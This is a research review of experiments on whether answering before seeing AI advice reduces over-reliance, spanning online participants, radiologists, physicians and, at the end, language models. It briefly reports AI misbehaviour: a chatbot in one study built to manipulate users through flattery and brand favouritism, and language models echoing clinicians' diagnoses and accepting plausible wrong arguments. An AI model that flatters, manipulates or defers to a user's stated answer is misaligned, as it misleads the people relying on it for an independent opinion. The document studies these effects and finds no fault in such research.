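People who answer before seeing AI advice should be less likely to accept advice that conflicts with their own view than people who see the advice first. This should reduce over-reliance when the advice is wrong but increase under-reliance when it is right. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) describes the effect of cognitive forcing in the same way. Estimates on a scale may be an exception, because answering first can lead more people to adopt advice that is close to their own guess.

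The resistance should be strongest among people who are knowledgeable or confident. If it comes mainly from having an opinion, giving people time to study the case before they see the advice should have a similar effect, even if they don't record an answer. If commitment matters, recording the answer should add to the effect, especially when colleagues can see it.

Whether accuracy improves depends on how much each kind of acceptance falls. With H as the acceptance rate for correct contrary advice and F as the rate for wrong contrary advice, answering first raises accuracy only if:

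(fall in F) × P(only the human right) > (fall in H) × P(only the AI right)

This assumes that people's own judgments are equally good under both designs. In the earlier example, the radiologist alone is right on 14 percent of X-rays and the program alone on 24 percent, so F would have to fall by more than 1.7 percentage points for every point that H falls. If she were right on 80 percent of X-rays and the program on 70 percent, F would have to fall by only about 0.6 points for every point that H falls.

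Answering before seeing the AI's advice should raise accuracy only if it helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, or if the AI is less accurate than they are. People who accept almost everything a more accurate AI tells them are a small exception, because a little more caution could help them even if they get no better at judging the advice.

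## Do people resist wrong AI advice better when they answer first?

Researchers have mostly tested whether answering first helps people resist wrong AI advice on members of the public, whom they can recruit online by the hundred and give problems with known answers. In the best-known experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, people accepted less wrong advice when they had to get past an obstacle to see it. Answering first was only one of the obstacles, and experiments that tested it separately found small effects or none.

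### Less over-reliance, same accuracy

The 199 participants in that experiment looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less carbohydrate but a similar flavor, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI recommended what to remove and what to add. For a quarter of the meals, it wrongly recommended removing the ingredient with the second most carbohydrate, which contained little. Participants could have noticed this mistake by looking carefully at the photograph.

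Some participants worked without the AI. Others got its advice upfront with an explanation, and one version also warned them when the AI was unsure. The rest used one of three cognitive forcing designs, which showed the advice on request, after the participant's own first answer, or after a 30-second wait, all with the same kind of explanation.

The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove. The figures for correct advice are estimates calculated from the other two rows and the AI's 75 percent accuracy.

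| Meals | No AI | Upfront advice | Three forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, people's choices matched it 64 percent of the time if it was shown upfront and 48 percent of the time in the forcing designs. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people using them still found the right ingredient on only about a quarter of these meals, compared with about half for people without the AI.

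The forcing designs barely changed accuracy over all the meals. They raised it by 19 percentage points on meals where the AI was wrong and apparently lowered it by about five points where the AI was right. Correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so the loss canceled most of the gain. When participants also had to pick the best replacement, they got both choices right on 33 percent of meals with the forcing designs and 35 percent with upfront advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

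### How much of this came from answering first?

Buçinca and colleagues reported accuracy and reliance for the three forcing designs combined. They found no significant differences among the three, but the experiment was too small to show that the designs worked equally well. Participants made 663 decisions about wrong advice across two upfront designs and three forcing designs, or roughly 130 per design. Even if every decision were independent, two designs could differ by ten percentage points without the difference being statistically significant. The comparison is weaker still because the decisions were not independent, as each participant made three of them per design.

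The on-demand button alone could also have produced much of the combined effect. Participants who never clicked it were in the same position as people without the AI, who were right on 49 percent of the meals that the AI got wrong. If participants clicked as rarely as people did in the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, they never saw many of the wrong suggestions they were counted as resisting. Everyone who got answer-first advice saw the suggestion.

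Later papers nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence for answering first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) says it showed that people who judged before seeing wrong advice performed better than people who saw the advice first. The published figures support that statement for the three forcing designs as a group, but don't include separate results for the answer-first participants.

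### Who gained, and who disliked it

Need for cognition is a personality trait, defined as how much someone enjoys mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and divided participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, people with a high need for cognition identified the right ingredient on 8 percent of meals with upfront advice and 29 percent with the forcing designs. For people with a low need for cognition, the figures were 9 and 26 percent. Both groups improved significantly at this part of the task, but only the high group improved significantly at the full task, from 2 to 11 percent. The low group went from 3 to 6 percent.

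Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing designs mainly help people who already like to think (those with a high need for cognition), and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites this as one reason to consider a person's need for cognition when choosing their AI support. The evidence is fairly weak. Improvement was significant in one group and not in the other, but that doesn't establish that the groups differ. Their gains in choosing which ingredient to remove were similar (21 and 17 points), and neither group became more accurate over all the meals.

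People with a low need for cognition also accepted wrong upfront advice less often than the other group (50 percent versus 77 percent). This didn't make them more accurate, because they more often chose a different wrong ingredient. Measuring only over-reliance would therefore have made their judgment look better than it was.

Average ratings of the forcing designs were less negative than Buçinca's comment, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, that participants disliked them. When asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system frequently, participants gave the forcing designs an average of 3.62, compared with 3.78 for upfront advice and 3.13 for working without the AI. The difference between the forcing designs and upfront advice was not significant. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95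 compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task harder.

The participants with a high need for cognition, who seemed to benefit most from the forcing designs, were also the ones who disliked them. They rated how much they wanted to use the system at 3.44 with the forcing designs and 3.75 with upfront advice, and they also trusted the AI less. The other participants had no significant preference. Perhaps people who think hard about a problem anyway see little point in an interface that makes them do so. They might also have trusted the AI less because they noticed more of its mistakes. These ratings, too, combine all three forcing designs, so participants may have objected to the 30-second wait more than to answering first.

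### Good first judgments that didn't last

Agudo and colleagues tested the effect of answering first on its own. Participants read about a criminal case, with witness statements that pointed either to guilt or to innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw a rating of "high" or "low" from a fictitious AI. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three cases each. The AI's rating agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third, so the AI was right 66 percent of the time. Participants did not know its accuracy.

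The upfront group saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it, then gave a final judgment without the rating on screen. The answer-first group gave their own judgment, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it.

In the answer-first group, 66.2 percent judged the third case correctly before they saw the wrong advice, and 43.2 percent did so afterward. In the upfront group, 34.2 percent were correct while the advice was on the screen and 36.8 percent were correct in their final judgment. Agudo and colleagues found that the difference between 43.2 and 34.2 percent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256). The gap between the two groups' final judgments is even smaller.

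Only 10 of the 74 people in the answer-first group and 15 of the 76 in the upfront group endorsed the AI's wrong rating. Most of the others who were wrong chose "medium", including 32 people in the answer-first group. The AI's rating made them doubt the witnesses but didn't convince them that it was right. The answer-first group therefore showed little over-reliance, even though their accuracy fell by 23 percentage points when they saw the rating.

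The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants, mostly from Mexico and Spain, and nine cases with clearer evidence, three of which the AI got wrong. Participants now gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100, but still used the three-point scale when they confirmed or modified the AI's rating. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the answer-first group put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average before seeing the AI's rating. The upfront group, who had already seen it, put it at 28.2. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 79.8 for the answer-first group and 70.8 for the upfront group.

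Once both groups had seen the AI's rating, the difference between them was no longer detectable. In the answer-first group, 21.1 percent accepted wrong advice at least once, compared with 24.2 percent of the upfront group. About the same share of each group was right in all three cases, 31.3 percent of the answer-first group and 29.5 percent of the upfront group. Being right in all three was a strict standard for both groups, since someone with a two-in-three chance of being right in each case would meet it only about 30 percent of the time.

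These results fit Koehler and Beauregard's finding that people who have seen advice can't give the estimate they would have made without it. They also show that bad advice can still mislead people who have already made a good judgment. Agudo and colleagues still recommend that people judge first, because the AI can then serve as a second opinion, but they want a third party to settle any disagreement.

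The experiments do not show whether answering first also makes people reject good advice, because Agudo and colleagues did not report what the answer-first group decided after seeing correct advice. In the first experiment, 63.2 percent of the upfront group judged both cases with correct AI advice accurately, compared with 35.1 percent of the answer-first group. But the answer-first group made these judgments before seeing the AI's rating, so the comparison shows only that correct advice helps. In the second experiment, the corresponding differences were small and not significant.

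Few people in either group accepted the wrong ratings, so there may also have been little over-reliance for answering first to prevent. Real officials can be much more compliant. The experiments imitated RisCanvi, software that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time. Answering first might make more difference to people who would otherwise approve nearly everything, but they might also readily give up their first answers when the software disagrees.

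### When the answer is a percentage

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared upfront and answer-first advice on two tasks. In one, 1,156 people estimated the probability that defendants, if released before trial, would miss a court date or get arrested again. In the other, 732 people estimated the probability that borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Each participant judged 40 real cases and answered in steps of 10 percentage points.

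The algorithms were only moderately good at predicting risk. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who did not, the first algorithm would assign the higher risk to the one who broke them about 66 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for the loan algorithm was 71 percent.

Green and Chen scored each estimate with the formula:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms or the borrower defaulted, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30 percent scores 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1. The average scores were as follows.

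| Source of the estimate | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without advice | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People with upfront advice | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Answer-first group, before advice | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Answer-first group, after advice | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People with upfront advice and outcome feedback | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who answered first scored higher in both tasks than people who saw the advice upfront, but only slightly. Someone who said "30 percent" for every defendant would have scored about 0.781, almost the same as the answer-first group. Green and Chen compared each of four alternative designs with upfront advice. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, the advantage of answering first (p = 0.041 for defendants and 0.019 for loans) would not be statistically significant. The advantage is somewhat more convincing because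 it appeared in both tasks.

The answer-first group did better than people without advice mostly because their first answers were already better. Those answers scored 0.022 higher for defendants and 0.042 higher for loans, and seeing the algorithm's estimate for the case added only another 0.010 and 0.014. Green and Chen think that people learned from the algorithm's earlier estimates. First answers improved during the defendant task, and improved sharply after the first case in the loan task. People who saw the advice upfront may have learned too, but they never answered without it, so their learning can't be measured this way.

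There is no sign that answering first helped people recognize bad estimates. In both tasks, the answer-first group relied on the algorithm no more when its estimates were better than when they were worse. Average scores were higher in designs where people matched the algorithm's estimate more often. This suggests that the answer-first group did well mostly by using the algorithm more, rather than by resisting its mistakes.

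Outcome feedback made people's estimates worse. Outcomes are always yes or no, and after seeing the first one, many people began moving their own estimates toward 0 or 100 percent. In the defendant task, 42.9 percent of this group's first estimates matched the algorithm's, compared with an average of 26.4 percent on later cases. Extreme estimates lower the average score under this scoring rule. For defendants with a true risk of 30 percent, always answering 0 percent earns an average of 0.70, while always answering 30 percent earns 0.79.

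Green and Chen also found that people raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones when the algorithm's estimate was higher than their own. On a scale where 1 means adopting the algorithm's estimate completely, this difference in influence was 0.38 with upfront advice and 0.07 with answer-first advice. But the two figures were measured from different starting points. For the answer-first group, the starting point was each person's own first answer, so any bias in that answer did not count. For the upfront group, it was the average estimate of people without advice. A second measure, how far final estimates departed from the algorithm's, avoids this problem and also favored answering first, with a racial gap of 0.6 percentage points compared with 2.3 for upfront advice.

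Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, repeated the timing comparison using cases of people sentenced in Pennsylvania. Participants gave both a percentage and a yes-or-no prediction of whether each person would be rearrested within three years. They each judged 40 cases and could see the algorithm's estimate for the last 26. Berger and colleagues later reanalyzed 1,983 of the study's cases and put the algorithm's accuracy on them at 67 percent.

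Fogliato and colleagues found that people performed nearly identically whether they saw the algorithm's estimate upfront or answered first. People who answered first ended up significantly closer to the algorithm's estimate, although the researchers had expected upfront advice to act as an anchor. The study also did not reproduce the racial difference in how people respond to an algorithm, which makes the reduction in that difference reported by Green and Chen less certain.

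After seeing the algorithm's estimate, the same participants moved their own percentages substantially toward it but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions of arrest to match. One possible reason is that the algorithm gave them only a percentage, and they often predicted an arrest even when they thought the risk was well below 50 percent. Someone who said "35 percent" and "yes" could accept the algorithm's estimate of 45 percent and still have no reason to change the "yes".

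The typical participant spent only ten seconds on a case, so first answers may have involved little of the careful thought that cognitive forcing is supposed to produce. That would fit the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, in which answering first did not help people recognize when the algorithm was the better judge. Guo and colleagues also found that participants performed better when they gave percentages than when they predicted yes or no.

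### Forcing steps in later experiments

Two experiments from 2026 give more reason to doubt that forcing people to think reliably protects them from bad advice. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes one by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) on decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. Among its 373 participants, three kinds of forcing step failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The failure was most pronounced among people with a low need for cognition, which somewhat supports the difference Buçinca's experiment suggested.

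In the other experiment, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran themselves, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example through flattery or by favoring a brand. Without protection, people followed 71.7 percent of its manipulative recommendations. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0 percent, which was not significantly different from either of the other results. They wrote this response after the chatbot's message, so the experiment didn't test answering first. But it does show that an extra step intended to make people think doesn't necessarily add to the effect of a warning.

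### Which predictions held up?

The psychological research predicted that people who answer first would accept conflicting advice less often, whether it was right or wrong. The meal experiment fits this prediction, since people in the forcing designs copied fewer mistakes and apparently made less use of correct advice. But its published results don't show how much of the effect came from answering first. The courtroom experiments did isolate the effect of answering first, and people accepted wrong advice about equally often whether or not they answered first.

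The exception for numerical estimates has better support. Rader and colleagues had found that people who answer first are more likely to end up close to the advice, and the same happened when people estimated the risk of rearrest. This may have helped participants slightly in the experiments on defendants and loans, because the algorithms estimated risk better than the participants did. With a less accurate algorithm, the same tendency could make people's estimates worse.

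## What happens when clinicians answer before seeing the AI?

Clinicians know far more about their cases than online volunteers know about meals or defendants. If knowledge and confidence make people stick to a first answer, as the research on human advisers suggests, clinicians who answer first should be especially hard to sway. Several research teams have compared clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice with clinicians who saw it upfront. In most of these comparisons, those who answered first were no more accurate, and in some they were clearly less accurate.

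### Radiologists who rarely changed an answer

For *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave every finding a confidence score, and a red triangle flagged findings that scored at least 60 percent. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start. The other eight recorded their answers for each image, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise their answers.

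The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, so their final answers were almost the same as they would have been without the AI. Those 70 were about 5 percent of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. People in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed switched far more often.

| | Upfront advice | Answer-first advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
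| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% | |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Missed findings, as a share of those present | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| False alarms, as a share of findings that were absent | 8% | 9% | 6% |

The difference in agreement was statistically significant (p = 0.04 in a one-sided test), but the difference in accuracy was not, and the experiment was too small to detect a difference of one percentage point. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because only 7 percent of the findings were present. A radiologist who reported nothing wrong with any dog would have been right 93 percent of the time, more often than either group. The rates of missed findings and false alarms don't have this problem, and they also differed by only one point.

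Radiologists can agree with the AI by coincidence, but comparing findings just below and just above its 60 percent threshold helps isolate the influence of its flags. A finding that scores 59 percent is almost as likely to be present as one that scores 61 percent, but only the second is flagged with a red triangle. Radiologists with upfront advice reported 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it. The answer-first group reported 25 and 40 percent. That group made most of these judgments before seeing any flags, so its 15-point jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The extra jump in the upfront group is good evidence that the flags influenced those radiologists.

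This influence helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues checked this on the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, where the reference answers are most reliable. When the AI was right, radiologists were 96 percent accurate with upfront advice and 94 percent accurate when they answered first. When it was wrong, they were 62 percent accurate with upfront advice and 66 percent accurate when they answered first. Answering first seems to have reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, although the four-point difference is small compared with its margin of error.

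The flags had less influence on critical findings, which call for urgent care. Upfront advice increased radiologists' reporting of flagged findings from 65 to 67 percent when the findings were critical and from 65 to 76 percent when they were not. Radiologists may look carefully for critical findings regardless of the AI's output. Fogliato and colleagues chose to make this comparison after seeing their results, so it needs confirmation.

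Participants could also mark findings for which they wanted a colleague's second opinion. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 11 percent of the time with upfront advice and 6 percent with answer-first advice. For critical findings, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. The upfront group seems to have been more likely to doubt its own answer when the AI disagreed. These percentages are imprecise, partly because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. If the pattern is real, a hospital that uses answer-first advice to reveal disagreements can't assume that its radiologists will follow up on them.

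Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image. Fogliato and colleagues had expected answering first to slow people down, but the answer-first group often spent little time on the AI's output. That group rated the AI useful for 17 percent of the images, compared with 36 percent in the upfront group, though this difference could be due to chance.

The radiologists worked from a single image without the animal's history, and they knew their answers would not affect its treatment. They might have taken the AI's disagreement more seriously when diagnosing a real patient.

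### A randomized trial with 70 physicians

Physicians were much more willing to revise their answers in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 70 US physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, each received up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the answers on a 19-point scale.

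The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. In the upfront group, 27 physicians read its analysis before giving their own. In the answer-first group, 43 physicians worked with ordinary resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI produced its own analysis and a table comparing it with the physician's answers, with criticisms of each diagnosis. The answer-first group therefore received AI feedback as well as advice. The upfront group could also ask for the comparison.

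Average scores were 85 percent when clinicians saw the AI's advice upfront and 82 percent when they answered first. The estimated difference was 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 points in favor of answering first to 7.6 points in favor of upfront advice. The trial had enough cases to reliably detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't rule out a smaller difference that would still matter to patients.

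Everett and colleagues compare both results with a score of 75 percent for physicians using conventional resources. The study had no separate group without AI, and that score is the average for the answer-first group's own first answers. The answer-first group's gain of 6.8 points therefore comes from comparing the same physicians on the same cases, which removes differences in ability but includes any benefit from looking at a case twice. The upfront group's gain of 9.9 points comes from comparing different physicians. A third group that reconsidered its answers without the AI would have shown how much a second look improves scores.

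The upfront group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most directly affect treatment. That is about a third of a point on a four-point scale. This result is less secure than the overall comparison because it was one of several secondary outcomes, and Everett and colleagues tested it with a simple t-test that, unlike their main analysis, didn't account for differences between physicians and between cases.

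The AI's advice may also have been less useful to the answer-first group, because the model tended to repeat the diagnoses the physician had just given it. This could partly explain any disadvantage of answering first in this trial, which might disappear if the AI never saw the physician's answer.

Even so, after seeing the advice, the answer-first group's scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They may have revised more than the veterinary radiologists partly because an open-ended answer has many parts, so a physician can add a missing test without giving up the diagnosis. The AI also gave its reasons and invited discussion. The physicians had volunteered for a study of AI, and 91 percent were already open to using it for complex cases.

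The paper reports the AI's own score as 90 percent in its summary, 87 percent in its results and a median of 89.5 percent in its discussion. All three are higher than either group's average, so the trial gives no evidence of complementarity, although the differences were not statistically significant.

### Where upfront advice did much better

Upfront advice had a clearer advantage in two experiments by Cabitza and colleagues. In the first, 12 radiologists judged 240 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Each radiologist saw the advice upfront for half of the scans and answered before seeing it for the other half. For half of the scans in each group, the advice came with a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the AI.

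| Accuracy on knee scans | Less specialized radiologists | More specialized radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77% | 81% |
| Answer-first advice | 84% | 85% |
| Answer-first advice with heat map | 73% | 80% |
| Upfront advice | 81% | 85% |
| Upfront advice with heat map | 83% | 86% |

Across all the scans, radiologists were significantly more accurate with upfront advice than when they answered first (p = 0.033). But the advantage came from the scans with heat maps, where radiologists who answered first gave final answers that were slightly worse than their unaided ones. On scans without heat maps, they did at least as well answering first as with upfront advice.

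Cabitza and colleagues suspect that explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. That could explain why the heat maps did harm, but not why they did so only when shown after a first answer. The pattern may be due to chance, since no two designs differed significantly from each other.

The second experiment found the largest advantage for upfront advice of any study described here. Cabitza and colleagues randomly divided 44 cardiology residents and specialists into two groups, who diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms with a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time. In the answer-first group, residents' accuracy rose from 45 to 63 percent after they saw the AI's diagnosis, and specialists' rose from 66 to 68 percent. With upfront advice, residents were right 83 percent of the time and specialists 82 percent.

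These upfront scores are surprisingly high. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 electrocardiograms, and a score of 82 percent means getting more than 16 right. Even doctors who accepted all 14 correct diagnoses would have had to get 40 percent of the other six right despite seeing a wrong answer. Unaided doctors in the other group were right only a little more than half of the time overall. The upfront group must therefore have accepted nearly all the correct advice and often rejected the wrong advice. People in most other experiments were much worse at telling the two apart.

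The upfront group may simply have been better at reading electrocardiograms. Random assignment makes a large difference in ability unlikely, but with only about 20 doctors in each group it can't rule one out, and nobody can check because the upfront group never gave a diagnosis without the AI. Cabitza and colleagues recommend answer-first advice when a hospital introduces an AI system, and again at regular intervals, because first answers show how the software is affecting the doctors.

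*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, reports similar results for both tasks. On knee scans, accuracy was 84 percent with upfront advice and 77 percent with answer-first advice. On electrocardiograms, it was 82 and 66 percent. The two papers appear to share much of their data, so this is probably not an independent replication. The electrocardiogram study has the same number of doctors and recordings from the same hospital, and the knee study has the same number of scans from the same collection.

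The later paper also contains two experiments in which everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice. In one, 16 orthopedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and their accuracy rose from 79 to 88 percent with the advice. The AI alone was right 78 percent of the time, so this was clear complementarity, meaning that the doctors and the AI did better together than either did alone. In the other, 256 specialists and trainees judged videos of the digestive tract and improved from 77 to 80 percent, slightly below the AI's accuracy. Clinicians can evidently benefit a good deal from advice that arrives after their answer. But neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether earlier advice would have helped more.

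### Detecting a spot and judging what it is

In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018), three radiologists rated how likely each of 500 breast lesions seen on ultrasound was to be malignant. They first rated each lesion without the AI, then saw its assessment and rated the lesion again. After a four-week break, they rated 450 of the same lesions with the AI's assessment visible from the start.

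The table shows how often each radiologist would rate a malignant lesion higher than a benign one. The AI alone would do so 86 percent of the time.

| | Alone | Answer-first advice | Upfront advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 76% | 79% | 82% |
| Radiologist 2 | 75% | 77% | 83% |
| Radiologist 3 | 73% | 79% | 80% |

On average, the three radiologists gained about twice as much from upfront advice as from answer-first advice. The upfront gain was statistically significant for all three, and the answer-first gain for none. But the third radiologist did almost equally well either way, and three people are too few to generalize to other radiologists.

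A bigger problem is that all three radiologists used answer-first advice in the first session and upfront advice in the second. By the second session they had already rated the same lesions twice and seen the AI's assessment of every one, so they may have remembered some cases or learned when to trust the software. Barinov and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the comparison. Some of them also worked for Koios Medical, which sells the system.

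Earlier research on detection software had mostly found that the order made little difference. Barinov and colleagues suggest that this is because detection and diagnosis are different tasks. A radiologist searching for suspicious spots combines her own list with the software's, whichever comes first, and can add a spot without rejecting the ones she already found. But a radiologist who has concluded that a lesion is benign has to abandon that conclusion to accept a different one from the AI.

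*Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports that, in several studies of software that detects nodules on lung scans, radiologists worked faster with upfront advice but performed slightly worse. Upfront advice may therefore have an advantage mainly when the AI offers a diagnosis.

Abandoning a diagnosis can also be professionally uncomfortable. *The Devil's Advocate*, an article from the business school of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argues that showing AI advice after doctors have made their own judgment prompts them to compare the two explicitly, which makes a contradiction more noticeable. That contradiction may threaten the identity of senior experts, whose standing depends on making decisions independently.

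Upfront advice also made radiologists agree more with one another. In the ultrasound study, the correlation between two radiologists' ratings (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical ranking) was 0.42 to 0.55 when they worked alone, 0.56 to 0.66 with answer-first advice, and 0.62 to 0.75 with upfront advice. Two radiologists with upfront advice agreed more closely than the same radiologist did when rating 50 lesions twice without the AI, four weeks apart (0.53 to 0.60). The veterinary radiologists were also more consistent with one another when they saw the advice upfront. Agreement between colleagues who saw the advice upfront is therefore weaker evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

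### What before-and-after figures can hide

Many medical studies measure how clinicians perform without an AI and then with one, but don't compare the two orders. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what changed between the two conditions.

Thirteen clinicians looked at 100 images of eardrums and decided whether each showed a perforation, fluid in the middle ear or neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images in a different order, with the AI's prediction available before they decided. The study therefore compared upfront advice with a separate unaided reading, and nobody revised an answer they had just given. The AI was right on 95 percent of the images.

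The clinicians made 1,300 assessments in each session, and their accuracy rose from 64 to 90 percent. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. These figures could be read as 384 cases in which the AI helped and 46 in which it misled someone.

But in 33 of the 46 lost cases, the AI's prediction matched the clinician's correct first diagnosis, so it can't have misled them. Yi and colleagues conclude that these clinicians probably judged the same image differently three months later. Only the other 13 losses, where the AI's wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, could be due to over-reliance.

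The same inconsistency must also account for some of the 384 corrections, because some clinicians who were wrong the first time would have been right the second time without any help. The clinicians may also have improved at the task during the three months. A group that read the images twice without the AI would show how large these effects are. Answer-first advice reduces the problem because the first and final answers are only moments apart.

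Professors resisted the AI's advice more than residents did. When its prediction contradicted their first diagnosis, professors ended up agreeing with it 66 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for senior residents and 80 percent for junior residents. This fits Yaniv's finding that more knowledgeable people give advice less weight. Because the AI was so accurate, resisting its advice hurt the professors' accuracy. They started well ahead of the senior residents, at 79 percent accuracy compared with 65, but finished behind them, at 90 percent compared with 94. Professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's contrary prediction.

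None of this shows whether the clinicians would have done better or worse if they had answered first and seen the AI's prediction immediately afterward. One might try to find out by comparing their improvement with that in studies that gave advice after a first answer. There are many studies to compare. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a 2021 review of 38 chest imaging studies, counted 19 that gave advice upfront and 20 that gave it after a first answer, with at least one study in both groups.

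Studies differ in much more than when the advice appears, so comparing their results can exaggerate the effect of timing. Clinicians in the ear study gained 26 percentage points from upfront advice, while physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues gained about 7 points from answer-first advice. But the ear AI was 31 points more accurate than the unaided clinicians, while GPT-4 scored only 12 to 15 points higher than the unaided physicians, so the clinicians in the ear study had far more to gain. Within the physicians' trial, where both groups worked on the same cases with the same AI, the difference between upfront and answer-first advice was only 3 points.

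Averaging the results of dozens of studies does not necessarily isolate the effect of timing. If researchers who test upfront advice also tend to use better software or less experienced clinicians, the average gain will be larger for upfront advice even if timing has no effect. A reviewer can adjust for differences that the papers report, but not for those they leave out. Randomly assigning clinicians to see the advice before or after their first answer avoids this bias, because differences between the groups are then due to chance and shrink as more clinicians take part.

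## What changes when the adviser is a language model?

A program that detects nodules uses only the X-ray, so the radiologist's conclusion doesn't affect its output. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, responds to all the text in a conversation. If that text includes the person's answer, the model may repeat it. The model's advice is then no longer independent of the person's answer, even though the person answered before seeing any advice.

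A language model's agreement is worth less if the model has already seen the person's answer. Suppose a physician suspects a blood clot in the lung and the model also lists one as a possible diagnosis. This is a second opinion if the model worked from the case alone, but if it had already received the physician's answer, it may have copied the diagnosis. The list would look the same in both cases.

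### The physician's diagnoses in the AI's list

This happened in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where physicians in the answer-first group gave the AI their own answers along with the case. The AI's instructions were to analyze the case independently before considering the physician's input, but the transcripts suggested it didn't always do this, so the researchers went back and checked 58 cases, 29 from each group.

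The AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's first diagnoses in 48 percent of answer-first cases and 3 percent of upfront cases. The AI's recommendations included all of the physician's next steps in 52 percent of answer-first cases and 24 percent of upfront cases.

Physicians in the upfront group saw the AI's list before answering, so any overlap with their answers could have come from physicians copying the AI. Everett and colleagues therefore compared the AI's output in both groups with the first answers of the answer-first physicians, who had not yet seen any AI output. The 3 percent estimates how often the AI lists all of a physician's diagnoses without having received them.

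The difference in diagnoses is 14 cases against one, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But all 58 cases came from two patient descriptions, and another language model judged which diagnoses matched. The check also doesn't show that the AI's advice got worse. The AI listed five diagnoses and seven next steps, so it had room to include all of the physician's without dropping all of its own.

### How far models move toward a stated answer

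Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 published hospital cases. Each model first received the case alone, then the case with a clinician's diagnoses and recommended next steps, along with an instruction to do its own analysis. The AI's list had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's in 65.8 percent of runs without the clinician's input and 93.5 percent with it.

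When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, giving it to the AI made the AI's list include that diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain must be copying, because the right answer was in the text. When the clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis, the AI's list included it less often, by an average of 5.4 points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The AI in the trial was a version of GPT-4, so it may have been more easily influenced than many newer models.

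Lopez and colleagues also argued with the models after the models had chosen a diagnosis. This again gives the acceptance rates H and F, but for a model receiving advice instead of giving it.

| Model | Accepted a correct argument (H) | Accepted a plausible wrong argument (F) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
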